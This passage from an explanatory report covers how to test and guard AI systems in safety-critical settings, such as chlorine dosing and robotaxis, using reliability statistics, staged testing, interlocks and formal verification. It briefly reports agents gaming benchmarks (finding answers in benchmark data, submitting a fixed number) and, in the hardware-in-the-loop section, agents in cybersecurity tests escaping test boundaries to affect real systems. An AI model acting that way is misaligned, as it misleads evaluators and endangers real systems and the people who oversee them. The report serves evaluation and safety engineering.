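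Changes to the system limit the count just as much, because results from one version don't count toward the next. If the company retrains its model every year and runs the same version at all 43 plants, it never collects more than 43 plant-years on any version. By the zero-failure rule, 43 plant-years without an overdose support a claim of no more than one overdose in about 14 plant-years. An office that writes 100 drafts a day could check its 3,000 drafts in 30 working days, which is quick enough to be useful, but it has to start again if the provider updates the model.

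Pan and colleagues show how much the independence assumption can matter. They used the California disengagement records to test whether each company's rate per mile fell over time. Waymo's fell by about 2% a month, which would add up to a 40% improvement over two years. Under the usual assumption that disengagements are independent, the estimated monthly change was −0.021 with a standard error of 0.011, which is weak evidence of progress.

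But Waymo's disengagements were bunched, with monthly counts varying about twice as much as independent events would, perhaps because of changes in routes or in the fleet. Allowing for this raised the standard error to 0.016, and the trend could then no longer be distinguished from chance. Pan and colleagues would advise Waymo to keep monitoring and not report progress. The improvements at Cruise (about 7% a month) and Pony AI (about 14%) could still be distinguished from chance after the same correction, although Pony AI had only 43 disengagements. Waymo may well have improved too, but its 224 disengagements provided less information than 224 independent ones would have.

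### What the driverless miles show

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the zero-failure rule, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show the same for injuries.

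Those are minimum figures, since real cars will have some crashes. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to see about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Showing that the cars are 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance of detecting that difference if it exists, would take 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove that their cars are safe by test-driving them before release.

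Derek Jones, a software researcher, calls the 400-year estimate for driving 8.8 billion miles "just silly", because 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. His arithmetic is right, but someone would have to decide to release 100,000 cars onto public roads before this evidence existed, so it would come too late to inform that decision.

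Something like this has since happened on a smaller scale. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Over that distance they had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, while the company estimates that human drivers in the same cities would have had about 58. Although the numbers are small, luck can't explain the gap, because seeing 3 crashes is consistent with a true average of up to about 8.

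Waymo produced this comparison itself and chose the methods, but it publishes the underlying data, takes its crash counts from reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator, and has published the methods in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison covers only surface streets and adjusts for where in each city the cars drive but not for the time of day.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the insurance industry's research body, independently analyzed crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies have to report scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, so IIHS reviewed the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported. That left 64 for Waymo's driverless cars.

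| Crashes per million miles | Measured by | Waymo's cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Any reported injury | Waymo, to June 2026 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Any injury | IIHS, 2021–2024 | – | – | 81% fewer |
| Any crash normally reported to police | IIHS, 2021–2024 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% fewer |

The two injury results are almost identical, although they come from different researchers, methods and periods. That is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people per mile than the average driver on similar city streets. The IIHS result varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven little.

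*Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (Jacobs) reports that half of Waymo's crashes happened on streets with limits below 25 miles per hour, against 8% for human drivers. Slower streets may account for some of Waymo's advantage. The comparison is also with the average driver, which includes people driving drunk or falling asleep. The results apply only to Waymo, because other companies report their crashes but not their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

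Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed with no deaths, but at least one person has died in a crash involving a Waymo. *Data*, an Arizona news report on Waymo's safety figures, describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after an oncoming car hit them. Few people would blame the Waymo, but the human death rate also includes crashes that weren't the driver's fault. One death raises the distance needed to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 580 million.

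Waymo's cars now drive millions of miles a week, and even at 2 million a week they could pass both totals within three years. The national death rate would still be a rough comparison, because it includes deaths on freeways and country roads. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven enough to compare deaths, and its table groups them with serious injuries.

The 95% fall in that category makes a fall in deaths likely, because most fatal crashes are more severe versions of crashes that injure people. Waymo also simulated fatal crashes that had happened in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But Waymo ran the simulation itself and included only crashes that human drivers had. A self-driving car might kill people in some rare way that human drivers don't, and neither the injury figures nor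 the simulation would necessarily reveal it.

Software changes also make it harder to show that a system meets such a rate. Waymo reasonably combines the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each. The total is therefore good evidence about the company's process for building and checking releases, but weaker evidence about the current release. Waymo uses separate tests to approve each new release.

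Proving that an AI driver matches the human rate of road deaths would still fall far short of the targets for aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which falls in the SIL 2 band and is roughly 270 times the aviation limit. Waymo's whole record is about 11 million hours, or 1,240 years of continuous driving. The water plant with an unguarded AI would need nearly 50 times as many hours.

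## What should be tested before an AI system enters service?

Tests can find many of an AI's faults before it controls a pump, but they can't show that it will cause a chlorine overdose less than once in 20,000 years. Engineers test in stages. The early stages are cheap and can't hurt anyone, and the later ones replace artificial parts of the test with real ones.

| Stage | What the AI receives | Where its decisions go |
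|---|---|---|
| Data and envelope checks | Nothing yet | Nowhere |
| Offline tests | Old records or prepared tasks | A file, for marking |
| Simulation | Readings from a simulated plant | The simulated plant |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Simulated readings, through real equipment | Real controllers, with simulated water |
| Fault injection | Readings with deliberate faults | A simulated plant or a test bench |
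| Shadow running | Live readings | A log, while people run the plant |
| Limited release | Live readings | Real pumps, within tight limits |

### Deciding what to find out

*The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a draft method for planning such tests. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation". An organisation puts its AI through "events" and uses "tools" to collect data on "blocks", which relate to what it wants to measure. For example, a water company could make dosing accuracy in muddy water a block, replay past storms as the event, and use a script that compares the AI's doses with a chemist's as the tool.

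*NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist* (Marks, 2026) describes the four stages of NIST's method. The organisation states its objectives, constructs the tests, runs them, and then interprets and questions the results. NIST deliberately gives no standard list of tests. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, approves because he has seen organisations get very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. One question he would ask about any evaluation is what it didn't test.

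A company that designs its own tests can make them easy to pass. A small water company may also not know enough about AI to notice which tests are missing. Someone other than the vendor should therefore choose at least some of the tests.

### Data and the operating envelope

Testers should first check whether the data covers the conditions in which the system will work. If a river has four big storms a year, three years of records contain about 12 storms, and the testers need to hold some of those back for testing. Staff can plot the temperature, flow and cloudiness in the records to find gaps. They then have to collect more data for the missing conditions or keep the AI from being used in them.

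The records may also be wrong. A chlorine sensor that reads low for a month leaves a month of misleading data. Operators may have chosen some bad doses, and a model that learns to copy operators will copy those too. In *TAIGR*, an account of Idaho National Laboratory's work on AI for the power grid, the data scientist Patience Yockey says testers need to look for weaknesses in the data as well as in the AI's design and implementation.

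Testers should keep whole storms, or the whole of the most recent year, out of the training data and test the model on those. Readings five minutes apart are almost identical, so if the testers pick test readings at random, the model will have learned from the readings on either side of nearly every one, and it will score far better than it would on a new storm.

These checks don't involve running the model, so they can't show how it behaves. They also can't cover a condition nobody thought of, such as a chemical spill from a factory upstream.

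### Offline tests

In an offline test, testers give the system stored inputs and mark its answers. The water company can replay the storm records it held back. An employer can give the drafting assistant a few hundred past requests and check every reference in the drafts. These tests are easy enough to repeat, which is important because a single run can't show how much the system's answers vary.

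Rabanser and colleagues designed their study of AI agents around this problem. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as searching the web or changing a database, to complete a task. The study scores agents from 0 to 1, with 1 the best, on each of twelve metrics that cover four dimensions of reliability.

| Dimension | Metric | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Double each task's success rate, subtract 1, square the result, and average over tasks |
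| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 minus the average difference between runs in how often the agent takes each kind of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 minus the average share of steps that must change to turn one run into another |
| Consistency | Resources | Falls as cost, time and other resource use vary more between runs |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without, up to 1 |
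| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio after changes to data formats and field names |
| Robustness | Wording | The same ratio after rewording the task |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the agent was more confident about the success |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result (1 for success, 0 for failure) |
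| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks in which the agent broke no rule |
| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks in which it did (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

The first metric measures consistency separately from accuracy, so a task scores 1 if the agent completes it in all five runs or fails it in all five. A task that it completes in four of the five runs scores only 0.36. The assistant described earlier that always fails the same 10% of tasks would therefore score 1, while the one that has a 10% chance of failing any task would average about 0.7.

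Risk is the product of the two safety metrics, the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity. An agent that commits a medium violation in 2% of tasks has a risk of 0.01, and so does one that commits a severe violation, such as deleting a database, in 1% of tasks. Most employers would much prefer the first agent, so the separate metrics are more useful here than the combined one.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research tasks that involve browsing the web and reading files. In τ-bench, the agent handles an airline's customer requests, with a simulated customer and a database of bookings. The study used 26 of the τ-bench tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the model's randomness set to the minimum where the provider allowed it.

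They then made the tasks harder. They reworded each one five ways, with the typos and abbreviations that real users produce, renamed data fields, and changed date formats. They also injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of the agents' tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and another AI model checked the record of its actions for broken rules.

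The agents often failed tasks they had completed on another run, and even the newest models weren't reliably more consistent on both benchmarks. Across runs, the agents tended to choose the same kinds of action but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways of solving a task.

Rewording the task hurt some models' performance more than breaking their tools did. On GAIA, several models did much worse when the request had typos and abbreviations, although most leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench. The employer should therefore test the assistant with unedited requests from the staff who will use it.

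The good results with broken tools are less impressive than they seem from the 20% fault rate. In the published pseudocode, the test program retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of success. About 10% of the faults remain after three retries (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so the agents had to deal with a failed tool in only about 2% of calls.

Newer models, especially Anthropic's Claude models, were better at estimating their overall success rate. But on GAIA they were not noticeably better at telling which of their answers were wrong. An assistant that gives every draft 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone choose which drafts to check. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out failures.

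Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Overall, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench over the 24 months and barely at all on GAIA.

Rabanser and colleagues list several limitations. They used only two benchmarks and ran each with a single scaffold, the program that connects the model to its tools. Another scaffold might produce quite different results. The AI judge may make mistakes, and other researchers might reasonably choose different metrics. Reducing randomness may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time.

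Five runs per task are enough to compare models but not to detect rare failures. An agent that fails a task 1% of the time has a 95% chance of passing all five runs. The newest models in the study are from spring 2026, so later ones may do better.

### Long jobs and repeated jobs

Suppose an agent needs 100 steps to write a report, each step succeeds 99% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the report. If the steps fail independently, the agent produces a good report only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To reach 90%, it would need each step to succeed about 99.9% of the time.

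If an agent notices and repairs half of its mistakes, the chance of a good report rises to about 61%, and if it repairs nine in ten, to about 90%. *The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL)* (Kirgis, 2025) reports that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a candidate solution. Some of that difference may be because easier tasks are also easier to check.

The assumption that steps fail independently may also be wrong. If most errors occur in a few difficult reports, more than 37% of reports will have no errors. This is a good reason to test whole jobs instead of testing single steps and multiplying their success rates. Pan and colleagues also recommend that testers record what the agent does during the job, to catch unsafe actions.

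Repeated jobs have a similar problem. If an assistant has a 90% chance of getting a weekly report right, it has only a 43% chance of getting it right eight weeks in a row (0.9^8).

### When the score misleads

Benchmarks contain mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as incorrect answer keys. The models were much more accurate on the remaining 26 tasks. Their calibration also improved, because an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

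The scaffold can matter as much as the model. *HAL*, Princeton University's public leaderboard for AI agents, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 did drastically better on the CORE-Bench benchmark after researchers switched its scaffold and corrected some of the grading by hand. The researchers then declared the benchmark solved. The original score had badly understated what the model could do.

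Agents can also score too high by taking shortcuts. Kirgis describes an agent running Claude Sonnet 3.7 that found an answer in the benchmark's own data during a web search. Another agent, running DeepSeek V3, was supposed to reproduce a paper's results but submitted a fixed number when it couldn't process a file. An employer could have a similar problem if it tests a drafting assistant on letters from the company's website, because the model may already have learned from them.

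An accurate score can still mislead if the test doesn't resemble real use. Suppose a water company tests its AI on every day of one year, and the river floods on 12 of those days. An AI that gets every flood day wrong and every other day right would score 97%. The company should report the flood days separately, since they're the reason for running the test.

Developers can also improve a score without improving the system. Marks says that the TEVV-Athlon draft warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target. NIST recommends combining several kinds of evaluation, including tests in real conditions. Another NIST draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says that consistent practices for AI evaluations are "only beginning to emerge".

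### Simulation and real equipment

Replaying old records can't show how a different dose would have changed the water, because the records contain only the doses operators gave. In a simulation, the AI's dose changes the simulated water, which changes the AI's next reading.

Suppose dosed water takes 20 minutes to reach the chlorine sensor. An AI that resets the dose every five minutes might raise it after a low reading, detect no change, and raise it three more times before the first increase reaches the sensor. The water would then have far too much chlorine. Unlike a replay of old records, a simulation that includes the delay can expose this fault.

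Simulation can also show how one part's errors affect another's. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers put errors into the object detection and positioning of a simulated self-driving car. A statistical model in which an error in one part made errors in the others more likely fitted the results better than models that treated the parts as independent. Testing each part separately would have missed this link. But a simulation can't reveal failures caused by effects that its makers left out, such as a delay.

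In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the AI to the kind of controller, network and pump drive that the plant uses, while a computer simulates the water. This can expose ordinary faults, such as the AI sending a dose in milligrams per litre to a controller that expects a pump speed, or a slow network delivering commands in the wrong order. Because the water is still simulated, any mistake in the simulation remains.

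The test equipment must have no connection to the working plant. Pan and colleagues mention recent cybersecurity tests in which AI agents got past the tests' boundaries and affected real systems while safeguards were weaker than usual or switched off.

### Faults and harsher conditions

In fault injection, testers cause faults on purpose and watch what the system does. At the water plant, they could cut the network, block a pump or feed the AI a false reading. The worst faults produce believable readings. A dead sensor is easy to detect, but if a chlorine sensor reads slightly low, the AI will keep adding chlorine to water that already has enough.

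Testers have to decide beforehand what the AI should do in each case. The right response may be to hold the last safe dose and call an operator. Pan and colleagues count recognising that needed information is missing and referring the decision to a person as reliable behaviour. An employer can test the drafting assistant in the same way by removing a document it needs and checking whether it reports the gap or invents the contents.

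Pan and colleagues also cite experiments with injected network faults, which found that an agent's reliability depends on both the model and the software around it. An employer should therefore test the product that staff will use, because results from testing the model alone may not apply to it. Fault injection won't reveal weaknesses to faults that the testers didn't anticipate.

Accelerated testing, which manufacturers have long used for hardware, can find rare failures sooner. Pan and colleagues describe three forms of it for AI. Testers can run more cycles, such as a month's drafts in a weekend. They can also use harsher inputs, including deliberately misleading ones, or harsher conditions, such as bad weather or failing tools.

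Running more cycles helps only if the inputs vary or the system's answers do, and those of K-water's random forests don't.

Accelerated tests also can't give a failure rate for AI the way they can for hardware. A manufacturer can test a chip in a hot oven because heat speeds up known ageing processes, and a formula converts hours in the oven into years of normal use. No such formula exists for a neural network tested on muddy water. If the AI fails in water twice as cloudy as any on record, the company has found a limit but still doesn't know how often the river will reach it.

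Energy companies in the United States can get harsher tests through Mjölnir, a testbed that the Department of Energy's cybersecurity office, CESER (2026), and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched in April. Utilities and vendors upload AI models for running or planning the grid, and the testbed attacks the models. The results show how likely each model is to behave unsafely or leak sensitive data and how well it performs when something fails. Because every model can face the same tests, a utility can compare products before it buys one.

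Mjölnir's tests mostly cover attacks. A model could resist all of them and still make mistakes in an ordinary heatwave, when demand for power is unlike anything in its training data. A utility would need separate tests for such conditions.

In July, CESER (2026) added Stormbreaker, which tests LLMs and agents for power systems and other operational technology. Users can change one component at a time, such as the instructions or the tools, and measure the effect. They can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. A water company could do this in simulation by making the water cloudier in small steps until the dose the AI chooses leaves the safe range. It could then set the limit of the operating envelope well short of that point.

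### Shadow running

In shadow running, the AI receives live readings and chooses a dose every five minutes, but the dose only goes into a log while operators continue to run the plant. This tests how the AI handles dirty sensors, missing readings and changes in the river without exposing the town to its mistakes.

Staff have to examine the differences between the AI's doses and the operators'. If 2% of the AI's 105,000 decisions a year differ by more than a set margin, that is about 2,100 to check. Many will come from the same few days, which makes the work easier. A difference doesn't show which dose was wrong, so a chemist may have to work out the right dose for each of those days. Operators shouldn't see the AI's doses during the comparison, because they may start to follow them, which would make the results useless.

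Shadow running uses the real river, but it can't replace simulation because the operators' doses, not the AI's, determine the next reading. The repeated increases caused by the 20-minute delay might therefore never appear in the log.

The shadow run also has to last long enough to include several storms. An employer can complete a shadow run of the drafting assistant much faster, by having it draft the same letters as the staff for a few weeks.

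### Limited release with stop rules

In a limited release, the AI begins to act, but only where a mistake would do little damage. The company might start at one plant, during the day, with an operator present and a limit on how far the AI can change the dose. Pan and colleagues advise limiting early use to tasks in which a person confirms each result, and requiring that confirmation for irreversible actions until the controls have worked in the field.

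A stop rule specifies in advance which events will end the trial. Suppose an employer wants no more than one serious error per 1,000 drafts and decides to stop if it finds two in the first 500. If the assistant just meets the target, the trial has only a 9% chance of stopping unnecessarily. If the assistant has ten times the permitted error rate, the trial has a 96% chance of stopping. The rule is less useful for detecting smaller problems, since an assistant with twice the permitted error rate would still have about a 74% chance of avoiding a stop.

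The water company can't use a rule like this for overdoses, since the first one could poison people. It needs a rule based on earlier warning signs, such as a chlorine reading close to the legal limit or a dose that the operator had to override. These events are much more common than overdoses, so the company will learn something within months. It has to assume they're related to overdoses, which is reasonable for a dose that creeps upwards but less so for a sudden software fault.

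The company should write the rule before the trial starts, because after several months without problems, managers who have already paid for the system will find it easy to explain away one bad reading. The rule should also name who can restart the AI and require that person to have an explanation of what went wrong, which can be hard to get from a learned system. The plant also has to keep enough operators who can set the dose by hand, or nobody will dare to stop the AI.

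## Can independent guards make an unreliable AI system safe enough?

An independent guard is a separate, simpler device or program that blocks unsafe actions whatever the AI system orders. If a guard stops the chlorine AI's bad orders before they affect the town, the water company may not have to prove that the AI causes less than one overdose in 20,000 years. The overdose risk then depends on how often the AI gives a dangerous order and how often the guard misses one.

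### Interlocks and run-time assurance

Process plants have long used guards called safety interlocks. At the water plant, an interlock would have its own chlorine sensor and small controller. It would shut off the chlorine and close the outlet when the reading passed a fixed limit, whether the AI, a stuck pump or a typing mistake caused the excess.

An aircraft in flight can't shut down and wait, so aircraft engineers use a simplex design instead. A complex controller flies the aircraft while a monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to leave a safe region. If it is, the monitor hands control to a simple, well-tested backup controller. Engineers call this run-time assurance because safety depends on checks during operation.

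The monitor has to switch control from the AI to the backup early enough for the backup to recover. Suppose the chlorine in a tank must not exceed 4 milligrams per litre, the level can rise by 0.1 a minute, and the backup needs ten minutes to stop the rise. The monitor then has to switch at 3 milligrams per litre or lower. Switching at a lower level is safer but takes control away from the AI more often.

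ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, sets out this architecture as an alternative to proving a complex function safe at the design stage. The complex function can even be an off-the-shelf product not developed to aerospace standards. The guard's components, however, must meet whatever assurance level the safety assessment requires, according to AI Standards Hub (2021). A paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including engineers from the FAA, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explains the reasoning behind the standard's next revision.

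Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) applies the design to learned components. The company accepts that such a component may still behave unexpectedly, and relies on the architecture to keep that behavior from affecting safety. This works only if the engineers defined the safe region correctly and the backup can keep the system safe from any point on the region's edge.

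Aviation offers a partial precedent for trusting a guard more than the system it guards. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) cites aircraft guidelines under which a level C main system and a level A monitor can together count as level A. But a learned system would struggle to reach even level C, because it has no written rules for reviewers to trace. A guard for an AI system therefore has to do more than the guidelines require of a monitor.

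### Dividing the risk budget

Suppose the plant's interlock fails unnoticed about once in 100 years, and staff test it once a year. Each failure stays hidden for six months on average, so the interlock is out of action for half a year in every 100 years. This gives a probability of failure on demand of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. If staff tested it only every five years, the probability would be 0.025 and the interlock would drop to SIL 1.

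The plant also has an alarm that sounds before the interlock acts. If operators respond correctly nine times in ten, which is perhaps generous, they miss 1 dangerous order in 10. The interlock misses 1 in 200, so if the two fail independently, 1 dangerous order in 2,000 gets past both. An AI that gives one dangerous order in ten years would then cause one overdose in 20,000 years, which is the plant's entire allowance. IEC 61508 allows an ordinary control system to claim a rate of one dangerous order in ten years.

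The zero-failure rule gives the evidence needed to support each claim.

| Protection around the AI | Dangerous orders the AI may give | Plant-years without one | Time for 43 plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 20,000 years | 60,000 | 1,400 years |
| Operator alarm | 1 in 2,000 years | 6,000 | 140 years |
| Interlock | 1 in 100 years | 300 | 7 years |
| Both | 1 in 10 years | 30 | 8 months |

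With both protections, the company could collect its evidence before the next yearly retraining, provided all 43 plants run the same version. It could collect some of this evidence without risk, because a dangerous order in a shadow run counts even though nobody carries it out. Supporting the interlock's failure probability of 0.005 takes 600 trials without a failure, which a test bench could run in ten hours at one trial a minute.

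These figures assume the AI can use the whole budget. If it gets only the one-fifth share worked out earlier, it is allowed one dangerous order in 50 years. The company then needs 150 plant-years, or about three and a half years at 43 plants, which is longer than any version stays in service. But an equal split is probably too strict with the interlock in place, because the interlock also blocks many of the overdoses that pumps and people cause.

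### One fault, several protections

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the protections fail independently. Suppose the plant saves money by connecting the AI, the alarm and the interlock to the same chlorine sensor, and about once in 20 years the sensor starts to read far too low. The AI adds chlorine to correct the low reading. The alarm and the interlock work as designed, but they don't act because the sensor shows no excess. The town gets an overdose about once in 20 years, a thousand times as often as the budget allows.

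Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Separate sensors make it less likely but don't rule it out. The same technician may calibrate both with the same bad solution, or mud from one flood may coat both. If a shared cause disables the alarm and the interlock together for 1 dangerous order in 100, the share of dangerous orders that get through rises from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 95, and the plant has an overdose about every 950 years. An interlock ten times as reliable would lengthen that to only about 1,000 years, so the company should instead spend the money on finding out what the protections share.

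A guard may fail along with the system it guards because both rely on the same mistaken idea. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby explain that two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between tanks, and the one that the system rated healthier was in charge. That computer had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Both the pumping and the warning failed because the designers had the wrong idea of what made a computer healthy.

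The best protection for the water plant is a guard that measures something other than chlorine. A limiter can calculate the dose from the pump's speed and the flow of water. It would miss a delivery of chlorine at double strength, which a chlorine sensor would catch, so both are worth having.

### A guard that might be perfect

A guard can also have design faults, and it might fail on the same difficult inputs as the AI. Knight and Leveson's separately written programs failed together, so an engineer can't simply multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail. Burns and Littlewood point out in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* that the same experiment also found considerable benefits from voting on average. But it is hard to know how much benefit a particular pair provides.

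Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem when one channel is complex and the other is very simple. The simple channel might have no design faults, in which case it would never fail. They call such a channel "possibly perfect". An assessor estimates the probability that it isn't perfect, rather than how often it fails.

Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. The pair fails only if A fails on some demand and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Whether B is imperfect is a fixed fact about B and is the same for every demand. Learning that A has just failed on a difficult demand therefore reveals nothing about it, and the two probabilities can be multiplied:

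P(pair fails) ≤ p<sub>A</sub> × p<sub>B</sub>

Here p<sub>A</sub> is the probability that A fails on a demand and p<sub>B</sub> is the probability that B is imperfect. The two can be multiplied because p<sub>B</sub> isn't a failure rate.

The assessor still has to allow for mistakes common to both channels, such as a wrong safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C for these. With 10⁻³ for A, 10⁻² for B and 10⁻⁵ for C, the pair's probability of failure is at most about 2 × 10⁻⁵. If A and B both improved to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C. For similar reasons, British assessors often refuse to credit any system with a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵.

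The idea came from Sizewell B, the British nuclear plant. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought that much code could plausibly be called faultless, so the system was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Either this system or a hard-wired backup that doesn't depend on software can shut down the reactor.

At the water plant, the AI would be channel A and the interlock channel B. The 0.005 covers the interlock's breakdowns but not mistakes in its design. If the company thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a mistake, it should raise the figure to 0.006. The AI may then give only one dangerous order every 12 years instead of one every ten. For a complicated guard with a 1 in 10 chance of a design mistake, the limit would be one about every 210 years.

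The weak point is the estimate of p<sub>B</sub>. Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. An engineer who puts the chance of a mistake at 1 in 1,000 is giving an informed opinion, and a company that wants to save money will be tempted to choose an optimistic engineer. The argument at least makes clear which opinion the safety claim rests on. A single design fault found in the final tests also invalidates the argument, and the company then has to replace the guard.

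### Proving that a neural network obeys a rule

Nobody could plausibly call a large learned model perfect, but researchers can sometimes prove that a small one obeys a particular rule. A test checks one input at a time. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) defines formal verification as a mathematical proof that a network behaves correctly for every input in a specified region.

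The program that looks for the proof, called a verifier, usually starts by calculating limits on what each layer of the network can output. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The first layer calculates their sum and difference, and the second adds those results to get 2x₁, so the output lies between −2 and 2.

A crude verifier calculates that the sum and the difference each lie between −2 and 2, ignores that they depend on the same inputs, and concludes that the output lies between −4 and 4. It therefore can't prove that the output never exceeds 3, although this is true. If it cuts each input's range in half and repeats the calculation for the four smaller regions, the upper limit is 3 or less in every region, which proves the rule. More sophisticated verifiers track the dependence and need fewer cuts. In the worst case, however, the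 number of cuts grows exponentially with the size of the network.

The classic case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each has 300 neurons and takes five inputs that describe the aircraft's situation. Researchers wrote ten rules for the networks, which amount to 186 checks across the set. The original checks in 2017 took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers completed all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved the rule in 139 cases and found an input that broke it in the other 47.

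The competition also shows how well verifiers cope with other networks.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Questions the winning verifier answered |
|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for simple control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Predicting the remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Sorting small images into 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |

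A neural network's size is only part of what makes it difficult to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes questions about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of them concern changes to a single pixel. The competition's vision transformers, which have the type of architecture behind LLMs, had only about 70,000 parameters because their makers shrank them to make verification more feasible. Verifiers can readily handle a dosing network with a handful of inputs.

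A proof about how an LLM responds to everything a user might type is far out of reach. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points to the number of possible inputs, which grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible requests ten items long. It concludes that practical verification needs inputs with a structure that a short description can capture. Kaulen and colleagues include one modest alternative, networks of about 4,000 parameters that sort sentences into two classes and could screen the requests sent to a larger model. The proof covers only what happens after a separate, unverified language model has converted each sentence into numbers.

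Verifiers have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed verifier and 1 from the winner. The runner-up, which its makers built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, had none. A clean record doesn't guarantee that a verifier is correct, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and detect a false proof only when some verifier finds an input that contradicts it. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its numbers.

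A proof covers only the rule someone wrote down. The water company might prove that its network never raises the dose when the remaining chlorine reads above 2 milligrams per litre. That would not show that the dose is high enough to kill germs, or protect against a sensor that reads 1 when the true level is 3. Because the proof applies to one decision at a time, it also would not rule out the earlier example of an AI that raises the dose every five minutes while the first increase is still on its way to the sensor. To rule that out, the company would have to include a model of the plant's pipes in the proof, as the makers of the competition's control tasks did with their own systems, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model.

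A pump limiter can enforce a simple maximum dose without any proof about the AI's behavior. Verification is more useful for reducing how often the AI gives orders that the limiter has to block.

### Where guards fail

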